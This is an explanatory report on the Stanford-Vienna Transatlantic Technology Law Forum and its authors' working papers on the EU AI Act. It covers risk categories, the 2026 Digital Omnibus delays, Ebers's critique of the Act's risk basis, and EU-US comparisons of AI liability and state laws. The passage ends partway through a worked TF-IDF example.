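# The Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum and its work on the EU AI Act

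## What is the Forum, and how does it connect Stanford with European law?

The Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF, or the Forum) is a joint programme of Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna School of Law. Its members compare how the European Union and the United States regulate technology, and publish their work in two series of working papers and a newsletter. Several of those papers deal with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

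### Founding, funding and people

The two law schools set up the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum in 2004, and the Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology (Stanford LST) runs it on the American side. The Forum gives a partly commercial reason for its existence. It says Europe and America share basic political values but treat many technology questions differently, which creates trade barriers and legal uncertainty in a market of 450 million people in Europe and 330 million in America. The Forum set out to promote a "balanced approach" to these questions and to bring academics, companies, officials and legislators together to discuss them.

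The Forum says that a grant from the Microsoft Corporation funds it, but its overview page does not give the grant's size or date. The funding source matters to readers because Microsoft sells software and AI services in Europe and has to obey many of the laws that the Forum's authors comment on. The grant alone is not evidence that Microsoft influences what the authors write.

Three people direct the Forum, according to the University of Vienna's *Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum* page: Siegfried Fina, a law professor at Vienna; Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford; and Roland Vogl, the executive director of Stanford LST. They also edit the main working paper series. Fina, who co-founded the Forum and is a visiting professor at Stanford, provides much of the link between Stanford and European law. According to his Stanford Law School biography, *Siegfried Fina*, he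 developed Stanford's course on EU law, a working paper series on the subject, a student fellowship and a student prize. In 2009 the EU awarded him a Jean Monnet Chair, a distinction for teaching and research in EU law. The fellowship and prize also carry the Jean Monnet name.

The Forum lists education, research and think-tank work as its three activities. It teaches American lawyers and policymakers about EU technology law, and their European counterparts about American law. Its research compares the two systems. As a think tank, it aims to give recommendations to the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws) and the US government, and to build a lasting "Transatlantic Technology Law Dialogue". Its overview page lists no recommendations it has delivered, so the think-tank work is best read as an aim.

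The Forum's five priority areas are antitrust, biotechnology, information technology, intellectual property and nanotechnology law. The list seems to date from the Forum's early years, when nanotechnology was an active topic; No. 3 in the main series, from 2009, was about nanotechnology patents. Artificial intelligence isn't on the list, but it fits under information technology, and authors have written about it for years. Paul Opitz wrote on civil liability for autonomous robots in 2019 and Brian Haney on reinforcement learning patents in 2020. Warthon (2026), in *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, examined the gaps that AI agents expose in EU and US law.

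### From fellowship to working paper

Many of the papers come from outside researchers who are affiliated with the Forum for a year or more. The Forum looks for academics, doctoral and post-doctoral scholars, and practising professionals who propose their own research projects and generally have some experience in technology or business law. These researchers may work alone or with faculty at Stanford or Vienna.

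In April 2024 the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum accepted applications year-round for non-residential fellowships without a stipend. By August 2026 it distinguished residential Fellows from non-residential Affiliates and had no open call for either. It still offered Affiliates no funding, so an Affiliate usually has another job. Nikolaos Theodorakis, a frequent contributor, is a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, where he advises clients on European data protection.

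Stefan Heiss's fellowship is a typical example of how a project becomes a paper. Heiss, a fellow from 2022 to 2024, proposed an economic and legal comparison of American and European rules on who pays when AI causes harm. The project became TTLF Working Paper No. 112, a 39-page study of civil liability in light of the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

The Transatlantic Technology Law Forum encourages but does not require its fellows to publish through it, which helps explain why its *Former Fellows* page lists no publication for many projects, including Tim Dornis's on "algorithm hyperpowers". Gabriele Accardo registered a project on personal data and competition law, but the one paper under his name is about restrictions on online distribution. The papers that do appear vary widely in length. Luca Escoffier and his co-authors' paper on 3D printing in outer space is 16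 pages long, while Lukas Feiler's study of information security law is 695.

Stanford students can take part in the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum through its *Jean Monnet EU Law Student Research Fellowship Program*. A student who writes a research paper on EU law for credit becomes a Jean Monnet fellow, and the Forum lists the project publicly. There were sixteen fellows in 2024–25 and three in 2025–26. At least five of the sixteen later published in the Forum's EU law series, including Stella Zhou, whose paper compares enforcement under the AI Act with enforcement under EU data protection law. Fellows can publish within the same academic year, as Nicole Prescott, a 2025–26 fellow, did with *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026), which was out by 2 May 2026.

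The Forum's *Jean Monnet Student Research Paper Prize for EU Law* offers $1,500 and a guaranteed place in the same series for the best paper on EU law by any Stanford student, including undergraduates. The most recent call on the prize's page closed in June 2025, and the list of winners there stops at 2020.

The Forum's main series exists to share "work in progress", according to the front matter of *The Rise of Digital Protectionism* (Theodorakis and Tzeferakou, 2025). Authors alone are responsible for the content of their papers and may follow the citation rules of their home country. A separate note says that the opinions are not necessarily those of the Forum, its partner institutions or the research sponsors. The front matter lists the three editors but does not mention peer review.

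A claim in a working paper is therefore the view of the fellow who wrote it, not of Stanford or the Forum. Its credibility depends on the paper's reasoning and the author's expertise. Because the papers are works in progress, they can also go out of date without anyone correcting them. For instance, any paper on the AI Act from before the summer of 2026 may give outdated dates for the Act's strictest rules.

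### The two series and the newsletter

The TTLF Working Papers cover technology and business law in the EU and the US, and most of them compare the two. The newest is No. 154, *Algorithmic Couture* (Passador, 2026), which is dated 22 July 2026 and covers the use of AI in policing trademarks. The series goes back to the Forum's first years, and its second paper, on measuring media concentration, appeared in 2008.

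The EU Law Working Papers cover all areas of European Union law, with or without an American comparison. Stanford Law School's list includes papers on wine labels, citizenship by investment and the protection of wolves. The list had reached No. 128 by April 2026, and Prescott's paper in May was No. 134. Six papers between No. 91 and No. 122 have the AI Act in their titles, including Martin Ebers's paper on how to implement it.

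The Forum's newsletter, *Transatlantic Antitrust and IPR Developments* (IPR stands for intellectual property rights), carries shorter commentary on new laws and cases. As of February 2026, the Forum's *TTLF Newsletter* page listed 61 issues, dated from 18 November 2008 to 24 October 2024. The number of issues fell from six a year in 2009 and 2010 to two a year from 2020 to 2023 and one in 2024.

The October 2024 issue of *Transatlantic Antitrust and IPR Developments*, edited by Juha Vesala and Runhua Wang, covered an American bill on digital replicas of people, California's vetoed AI safety bill and a proposed European preference in buying digital services (Kazimirov, Lechevalier and Weiss, 2024). Fabien Lechevalier, who wrote the piece on the European preference, also published a working paper on the proposal with two co-authors, as No. 119 in the EU law series.

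### Teaching and events

Besides the EU law course for Stanford's students, the main teaching activity is an annual summer programme at Stanford called "Understanding U.S. Intellectual Property Law". It is for lawyers from other countries and ends in a professional certificate. Fina co-founded and co-directs it. The Forum also points applicants to two master's degrees awarded by the law schools themselves, Stanford's in law, science and technology and Vienna's in European and international business law.

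The documented work of the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF) on the AI Act consists of publications and student research. The Forum mentions conferences, seminars and workshops among its activities, but its pages on activities, fellowships and publications list no event on the Act, and its *TTLF Projects* page was blank in August 2026.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It is risk-based, meaning that a company's duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm its product could do. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. Lighter ones fall on the deployer, who uses a system professionally. If a software firm sells a tool that sorts job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer who uses the tool is the deployer.

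The European Commission describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- **High risk.** These systems may enter the market only if they meet strict requirements. Some are high-risk because of their use in one of eight sensitive areas, which the Act lists in its Annex III and which include education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Others are safety components of products such as lifts or toys, which already fall under the EU product laws in Annex I.
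- **Transparency risk.** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, needs a label.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other uses of AI carry no duties under the Act.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that 85 percent of AI systems would fall outside all of its requirements. The arguments over the Act are therefore mostly about a minority of systems, especially the high-risk ones.

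The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, write instructions for deployers, and make sure that people can oversee the system and that it is accurate and secure. Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Depending on the system, the assessment is done by the provider or by a "notified body", an outside organisation that national authorities have designated for the task. A substantial change to the system can require a new assessment. Once the system is in use, the deployer has to oversee and monitor it, and both the provider and the deployer have to report serious incidents.

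European standards organisations draw up harmonised technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. Without these standards, each provider has to work out alone what "adequate" risk management or "appropriate" oversight means.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, typically the large models behind chatbots. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Model providers have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties and since 2 August 2026 can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius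 and Tihomirova, of the law firm Sorainen, report that the Commission adopted the procedural rules for enforcement on 20 July 2026, including rules on access to a model's source code when an evaluation needs it.

The timetable changed in the same month. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise the Act and carry out assessments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden of compliance to these delays. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, days before a large part of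 the AI Act began to apply.

The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the standards. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* update notes, that idea did not survive the negotiations, and the legislators chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a known day, though the standards could still be late when it arrives. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule:

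| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
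| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

Under the original text, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027.

Besides postponing, the Omnibus added the ninth prohibition in the table, which concerns sexual images. It also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so an AI feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The AI Office gained sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

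Three older EU laws often appear in the Forum's papers alongside the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations may collect, use and share personal data, including when they may send it out of the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and requires the largest of them to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the most powerful platforms may treat rivals and business customers, for example by forbidding a search engine from ranking its owner's services above competitors'.

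## What have the Forum's authors said about the AI Act, and who has taken it up?

The Forum's authors began writing about the AI Act while it was still a proposal. Mauritz Kop welcomed the Commission's draft in 2021, Martin Ebers criticised the finished law in 2024, and Maria Lucia Passador asked in 2025 what it means for people who run companies.

### The proposal of 2021 and the law that followed

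The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. Kop (2021), a legal scholar affiliated with Stanford, summarised it that autumn in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, written for the Forum's newsletter. Kop arranged the four risk levels in a "pyramid of criticality", with voluntary codes of conduct near the bottom. A high-risk system would need a CE marking, which already shows that toys, machines and other products meet EU safety rules. Both the system and its data would have to pass a check before sale to get the marking.

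Kop liked the proposal. In the article, Kop praises the "courage and creativity" of legislating on such a subject and expects American and Chinese companies to adopt European standards to reach 450 million consumers. Kop mentions that the rules might stifle innovation, but gives the Commission's answer, which was to let developers test systems in supervised "sandboxes".

The summary is a poor guide to the current law. Kop gave the maximum fine as 6 percent of global turnover or 30 million euros, but the adopted Act allows 7 percent or 35 million for prohibited practices, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The proposal also had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the Council added it later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so Kop could not cover the duties that developers of large language models now have. Kop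 also called the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board an enforcement body, but the Board now gives recommendations and opinions, while the AI Office and national authorities enforce the Act.

The biggest difference concerns outside audits. Kop wrote of "heavy, externally audited compliance requirements" towards the top of the pyramid. But the European Union states in the Digital Omnibus that only biometrics, of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, currently involves notified bodies. The provider of a CV-sorting tool, an exam grader or a credit-scoring system normally checks its own product and puts the CE marking on it, so the marking is the seller's own assurance to buyers that the product complies.

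Outside assessment matters more for AI inside regulated products, because such AI is high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment of the product. Even then, under the Omnibus, the manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment if the product law offers that choice.

### Does the Act really follow risk?

Ebers (2024) was much more critical in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks that risk-based regulation is the right way to govern AI, but that important parts of the Act don't follow that approach.

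The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, commissioned the study. CCIA announced it in June 2024 in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes*, four months before the Forum published it as EU Law Working Paper No. 101. CCIA called the study independent, and Ebers acknowledges the association's support. CCIA has an interest in lighter rules, and most of the recommendations favor them. However, Ebers also lists places where the Act regulates too little, and readers can check most of the claims against the legal texts.

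Lawmakers who regulate risk can try to eliminate it, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against the cost. Ebers reads the Act's preamble as choosing the balance, and derives five requirements from that choice:

- Regulators weigh a system's benefits, including the cost of not using it, against its possible harms.
- The rules address what a system does, whatever technology it uses.
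- Regulators classify risks on the basis of evidence and a clear method.
- The burden on a company matches the risk of the particular use.
- Regulators can correct the classification if it turns out to be wrong.

Ebers finds eight shortcomings in the Act, several of which concern its list of high-risk uses. The Act gives the Commission criteria for changing the list, such as whether a use has already caused harm, but no EU document explains how the legislators applied them to the original list. The Commission conceded in 2021 that robust evidence of harm was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers.

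The resulting list is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. A tool that only finds duplicate entries in a dataset can be classed as high-risk because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then document why it deserves an exemption. Robots that chat with elderly patients and apps that give nutrition advice may fall outside the high-risk rules because they are not medical devices. Ebers also criticizes the Act for leaving out self-driving cars, but this objection is weaker because separate EU product laws cover vehicles, and the EU plans to add matching AI requirements to those laws.

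The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Ebers objects that risk also depends on a model's design, training quality and use, and that models below the threshold can be just as risky. Ebers also reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. Still, a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance much more easily than "impact on society".

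The Forum's authors also object that the Act's definition of AI covers some predictable, logic-based software, which then carries the same duties as machine learning. Another complaint is that, because the Act applies on top of older laws on data protection, medical devices and machinery, a company may have to prepare two sets of documents, answer to two authorities and, at worst, pay two fines for the same facts.

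Ebers's remaining objection is that risk regulation is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Ebers argues that an action either violates a right or doesn't, whereas risk analysis is concerned with society as a whole and can permit grave harm to a few people. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because adding a benefits test to the Act would make the problem worse if rights should not be traded off against other goods. Ebers does accept that unquantifiable harms may call for a different kind of regulation.

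Suppose a company sells a neural network that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

Ebers cites studies in which some opaque systems were more accurate than systems that people can follow. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does too. A simple rule-based program for the same task could face the same requirements as the network, though its behaviour is easier to predict. The network is high-risk because of its legal status as a device, whatever its error rate in hospitals. The company must also satisfy two laws that define terms such as "provider" differently. Years of good results would not take the network out of the high-risk category, because the Commission's power to remove uses from the high-risk list covers Annex III and not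 medical devices.

The example fails most of the test, but less badly than it first seems. As Ebers points out, the Act requires only "sufficiently" transparent systems and "appropriate" accuracy, and regulators could interpret those words to allow the more accurate network.

### Fixed categories and later repairs

There is a good case for fixed categories, based partly on Ebers's own material. If evidence of harm is scarce, regulators who judge case by case have to either wait until people get hurt or trust the seller's estimate. With a list, a company knows before it starts building whether the strict rules will apply, and authorities in every member state have the same starting point. A list also lets elected legislators choose which rights need extra protection, which seems right if nobody can measure violations on a scale.

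The list isn't completely rigid either, since the Commission can amend it and a provider can show that a listed system poses no significant risk. Ebers objects that this puts the burden of proof on the provider, but the provider knows the system best. The defence of the list fails when companies can't tell which category their systems are in. That happened with AI in products because, according to the Omnibus, the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply.

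Other critics think the Act protects people too little. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, doubts that the Act's regulatory structure will give people effective protection.

Ebers thinks the Commission can repair much of the Act without going back to Parliament. It can issue guidelines, which don't bind the courts but often influence them. It can also amend parts of the Act through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. Codes of practice and technical standards can fill in the rest. Only some conflicts with other laws need new legislation.

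The EU has made some of these repairs. Ebers wanted guidelines that use practical examples to separate high-risk systems from others. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contain such examples. According to the draft text, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves. Ebers would use these to reduce the burden on predictable software. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the definition of AI.

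Ebers wanted the Commission to use delegated acts to revise Annex III on better evidence, to treat benefits as a separate criterion, and to replace or supplement the computing threshold. The Omnibus instead amended the Act itself by narrowing the definition of "safety component", which still depends only on danger, not benefits. It also requires delegated acts by August 2027, but to limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. That might help makers of the X-ray network.

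Ebers asked for a code of practice that clearly sets out which systemic risks providers of large models must assess. The EU now has a code for general-purpose models, with commitments on managing systemic risk. Unlike a harmonised standard, it gives providers no legal presumption of compliance. The first such standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

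The closest match is in machinery, one of Ebers's three examples of double regulation. The Omnibus moved most of the AI requirements for machines into the EU's machinery law, where they are to apply by August 2028. Under the Omnibus, authorities that enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act are also to take each other's fines into account when they punish the same conduct, which partly addresses the concern about double punishment.

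### Duties inside the company

In *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (No. 122 in the EU law series), Passador (2025) examines who inside a company has to act on the law. According to the paper, board secretaries have to build AI into the board's procedures and make sure directors understand its risks and opportunities. Compliance officers set up risk management, carry out impact assessments and handle reports to regulators. In-house lawyers work out who is liable for what, negotiate protection in contracts and look for conflicts between countries' rules. Passador stresses that this also applies to American companies whose systems reach the EU market.

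The Act supports only part of this. Its duties fall on providers and deployers, which are usually companies, and it doesn't give tasks to board secretaries, in-house lawyers or compliance officers by name. It does require some division of labour. Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system must set out the responsibilities of management and other staff, and under Article 26 a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence. The company decides which officer does what. Passador acknowledges this, describing the paper's framework as one that the Act "leaves implicit". The paper's division of tasks is therefore sensible advice on organising compliance, but the Act doesn't require it.

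EU guidance on the largest models covers companies' internal organisation in more detail, though it too avoids job titles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the code's commitment that providers allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could assign some of them to Passador's compliance officers, but the code leaves that open.

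Other papers in the series each cover a single use of AI. Stanford Law School lists Bruno Zulehner's paper on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces as No. 91, and Julia Małgorzata Kalus's paper on discrimination in credit checks as No. 112. (No. 112 in the Forum's other series is Stefan Heiss's paper on liability.) The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists real-time biometric identification by police in public places as a prohibited practice, and credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use.

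### Readers, citations and influence

Kop's article has had 3,425 downloads on the research repository SSRN, according to Kop's record there. A copy is also on Futurium, a European Commission website, as a post to the European AI Alliance, an online community that the Commission hosts. Nothing on the page suggests that the Commission chose or approved the article. Kop almost certainly posted the copy. The page shows no account name, but the post gives Kop as the author and opens with "Dear all, it is my pleasure to share new Stanford tech policy research", and a blog post under Kop's name introduces the article with nearly the same phrase.

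Kop also wrote that Article 49 of the proposal, on CE marking, was "in line with my recommendations". Kop's paper can't have influenced the proposal, because it was finished in September 2021, five months after the Commission published its text. Kop may have meant earlier recommendations, but doesn't say when or to whom they were made. As Kop points out, the Commission also had an obvious model in the existing CE marking for products. The remark therefore shows only that Kop and the Commission agreed. In the adopted Act, Article 49 is about registering systems in an EU database.

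Ebers's paper has received more attention from scholars. Ebers published a shorter version in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2024. Ronit Justo-Hanani of Tel Aviv University cites it in a political science conference paper, *Risk-Based Approach to EU AI Act*, but the citation supports the general point that more and more governments regulate AI by risk and doesn't endorse the criticism of the Act.

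When CCIA released the study, it urged the new AI Office to follow the recommendations and warned lawmakers elsewhere against copying the Act without careful thought. A post on CCIA's blog, Project DISCO, recommends the study and repeats its argument that good implementation can solve many of the Act's flaws. CCIA commissioned the study, so its support is little evidence of whether anyone else found the argument convincing.

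It has not been established that EU or parliamentary documents cite any of the three works, which would be stronger evidence of influence. Ebers's proposals overlap with the Omnibus, but that doesn't prove they influenced it. The European Union attributes the changes to delays in putting the Act into practice and to what it heard in consultations. CCIA's lobbying may have brought the study to officials' attention, but some of the ideas were already circulating. Ebers notes that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had made similar proposals on overlapping laws and authorities in March 2024, three months before CCIA released the study.

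## How do its authors compare European and American AI law, and do the comparisons hold?

Some of the Forum's papers compare European and American law on a single use of AI. The University of Vienna's *TTLF Working Paper Series* lists one by Christine Carter on workplace surveillance (No. 102) and one by Amedeo Rizzo and Giorgio Hassan on tax audits (No. 124). Five other papers compare the two systems more broadly. American policy has changed so much since 2023 that the descriptions of it in the older ones need checking first.

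### Who regulates faster?

Theodorakis and Tzeferakou subtitled No. 128 "The Rabbit and the Turtle Race?". In the abstract of the project behind it, *Regulating AI in the EU and the US*, Theodorakis calls the AI Act the first global playbook for regulating AI. According to Theodorakis, the United States was holding back because detailed rules could stifle innovation and look hostile to growth. The American example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document. Theodorakis doesn't specify there which side is the rabbit, but the EU was clearly ahead in December 2023, when its legislators agreed on the Act.

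The EU and US governments are no longer well described as racing toward the same goal. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI by a year or more, and President Trump has revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* finds more visible resistance to deregulation in Europe, where over 120 civil society groups protested against the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also covers data protection.

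### Prevention before sale, compensation after harm

In *On the Distinction Between Tort-Based and Risk-Based AI Regulation* (No. 131, April 2025), Rizzo and Hassan call the EU's approach mainly risk-based and the American one tort-based. Risk-based rules set out what a company must do before anyone gets hurt. Tort law lets an injured person sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care. According to the abstract, though, both sides want some of each approach.

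Suppose a private ambulance company buys software that ranks emergency calls. The software gives a low rank to a call from someone having a heart attack with unusual symptoms, and the ambulance comes forty minutes late. The caller survives with permanent heart damage.

In the EU, Annex III of the AI Act lists ranking emergency calls as a sensitive use. From December 2027, the vendor will have to look for errors like this one before sale, keep logs and let dispatchers override the ranking. The ambulance company will have to assign a competent person to oversee the tool. Authorities can investigate and impose fines, but the caller gets none of the money. The vendor may also have complied fully, because the Act accepts some remaining risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* links this to an older idea in safety regulation, that companies should keep risks as low as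 is reasonably practicable.

The caller needs other laws to get compensation. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* names the new Product Liability Directive and general tort and contract law. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires the caller to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the caller win, but the caller would still have to show that an earlier ambulance would have made a difference.

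In the United States, no general federal AI law would have required the vendor to test the software. The caller would sue under state law, the ambulance company for negligence and the vendor for a defective design. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Even if it is, the vendor's liability may depend on something close to negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of American law moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under that test, the vendor could argue that a more sensitive program would send ambulances to false alarms and delay them for other patients.

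So the caller could find it easier to prove a case in Europe, supposedly the less tort-based system. American litigation gives plaintiffs other advantages, such as class actions, broad access to the defendant's documents and sometimes punitive damages. But the American system is "tort-based" mostly because tort law is what remains when Washington withdraws preventive rules. Trump's January 2025 order doesn't mention liability for accidents, so it is hard to read as a decision in favor of tort law.

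Some of Rizzo and Hassan's European evidence was also out of date when their paper appeared. They cite the drafting of an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based lawsuits over AI easier, but the Commission had abandoned that proposal two months earlier, in February 2025. A claim against the ambulance company therefore depends on national law, which differs between member states.

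### Should safety rules decide who pays?

In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence & Civil Liability in Light of the EU's AI Act* (No. 112), Stefan Heiss (2024) argues that courts should not tie the standard of liability to safety rules such as the Act. Liability may need a higher or lower standard than those rules set, and it may be too early for regulators to know how people will use AI.

The ambulance case shows why neither compliance nor a breach should settle liability by itself. If the vendor passed every check but ignored complaints about missed heart attacks, compliance shouldn't protect it. The new directive is consistent with Heiss on this point, since compliance alone is no defence. If the vendor's only failing was an incomplete technical file, that failing didn't delay the ambulance. Here the directive partly departs from Heiss, because some breaches now count against the manufacturer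 automatically, though only breaches of rules that protect against the harm in question.

Heiss compared the Act with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which asked federal agencies to develop AI policies. Trump repealed the order in January 2025, shortly before issuing a replacement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The American half of the comparison is therefore out of date, but the repeal strengthens the argument. If courts had measured care by standards that agencies wrote under the order, a change of president could have changed what injured people could claim.

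Rizzo and Hassan recommend more public representation in risk regulation and standard-setting, more investment in enforcement, and strict liability for AI users, which means users would pay for harm however careful they had been. The "user" who would pay here is probably the ambulance company, but the abstract uses the word loosely and cites the Product Liability Directive, which is mainly about manufacturers, as a law on users' liability.

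Holding users liable gives the caller a defendant who is easy to find, and it makes the ambulance company consider how many calls to entrust to software. But the company can't retrain the model. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead make developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, strictly liable and void contracts that shift the cost to others. It seems better to hold developers liable for defects in the model itself, while users remain best placed to prevent careless use.

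*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares tort law with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and with no-fault funds. A fund could pay victims quickly, without a trial over who was at fault. It would do less than tort law to make future products safer unless companies' contributions depended on their safety records.

### American AI law in 2026

American law now has more preventive rules than the label "tort-based" suggests, but they come from the states. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires large developers to have a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). California also passed safety rules for developers in 2025. Colorado's 2024 law requires notice when AI helps make important decisions about people, but it had not taken effect by March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's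 *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports.

MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the AI laws states enacted that year addressed specific harms, and only 26 imposed broad duties on private companies. Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) reports that states have since changed or delayed many of the major ones.

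The federal government wants fewer state AI laws. *All Eyes on AI* (2026), from Theodorakis's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, follows the dispute. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what it called the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, minimally burdensome national standard that would override state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by mid-May. Meanwhile, at least eight states had enacted rules on chatbots, many of them to protect minors.

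Some state chatbot laws combine prevention with tort-like remedies. California requires operators of "companion" chatbots to have a protocol to prevent content on suicide and self-harm, and it also allows private lawsuits, as does New Hampshire. A company that follows only federal policy would overlook both California's protocol requirement and the risk of being sued under these laws.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, distinguish the piecemeal, largely voluntary US federal approach from what individual states do. A speaker quoted in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* made a similar point and added that Europe and the United States share concerns about trustworthiness, safety and competition. Rizzo and Hassan's distinction still describes federal policy, but it is a poor guide to what an American developer must do.

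### Can word counts compare legal systems?

Umberto Nizza, an adjunct professor at the University of Bologna, used software to try to measure the transatlantic difference. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (No. 138, October 2025) compares the AI Act with four of Trump's executive orders from that year. One removes barriers to American AI leadership. The others concern "woke AI" in the federal government, AI exports and permits for data centers.

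Nizza first cleaned the texts by removing punctuation and common words and reducing the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Nizza then applied TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies how often a word occurs in a text by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer texts. This should make distinctive words stand out.

Words such as "high-risk", "provider" and "conformity" score highly in the EU results, as do "national", "promote" and "support" in the American results. The highest score is 0.71, for "shall" in the orders, compared with 0.36 in the Act. Nizza calls this counterintuitive because the Act is the more prescriptive text, and explains that "shall" expresses presidential authority in the orders, while the Act often states duties in other ways.

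There is a simpler explanation, which starts with the weights. Nizza used a tool from scikit-learn, a free software library, but doesn't report the settings. According to scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer* documentation, the default weight is

ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1,

where n is the number of texts and df the number that contain the word. Nizza's table has two rows, so n is 2. A word found in both texts gets ln(3/3) + 1 = 1. A word found in only one gets ln(3/2) + 1, or about 1.41. The most distinctive word possible therefore gets only 41 percent more weight than a word both texts share. A shared word that occurs 200 times still beats a distinctive one that occurs 100 times, by 200 to 141. The scores mostly track frequency.

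"Shall" is in both texts, so its weight is 1 and TF-IDF adds nothing to its count. The default settings then rescale each row so that the squares of its scores add up to 1. If Nizza kept them, "shall" makes up about half of the American total (0.71² ≈ 0.50) and 13 percent of the European one. But a score then depends heavily on the other words in the row, as two invented texts show:

| | Text A | Text B |
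|---|---|---|
| "shall" | 50 times | 50 times |
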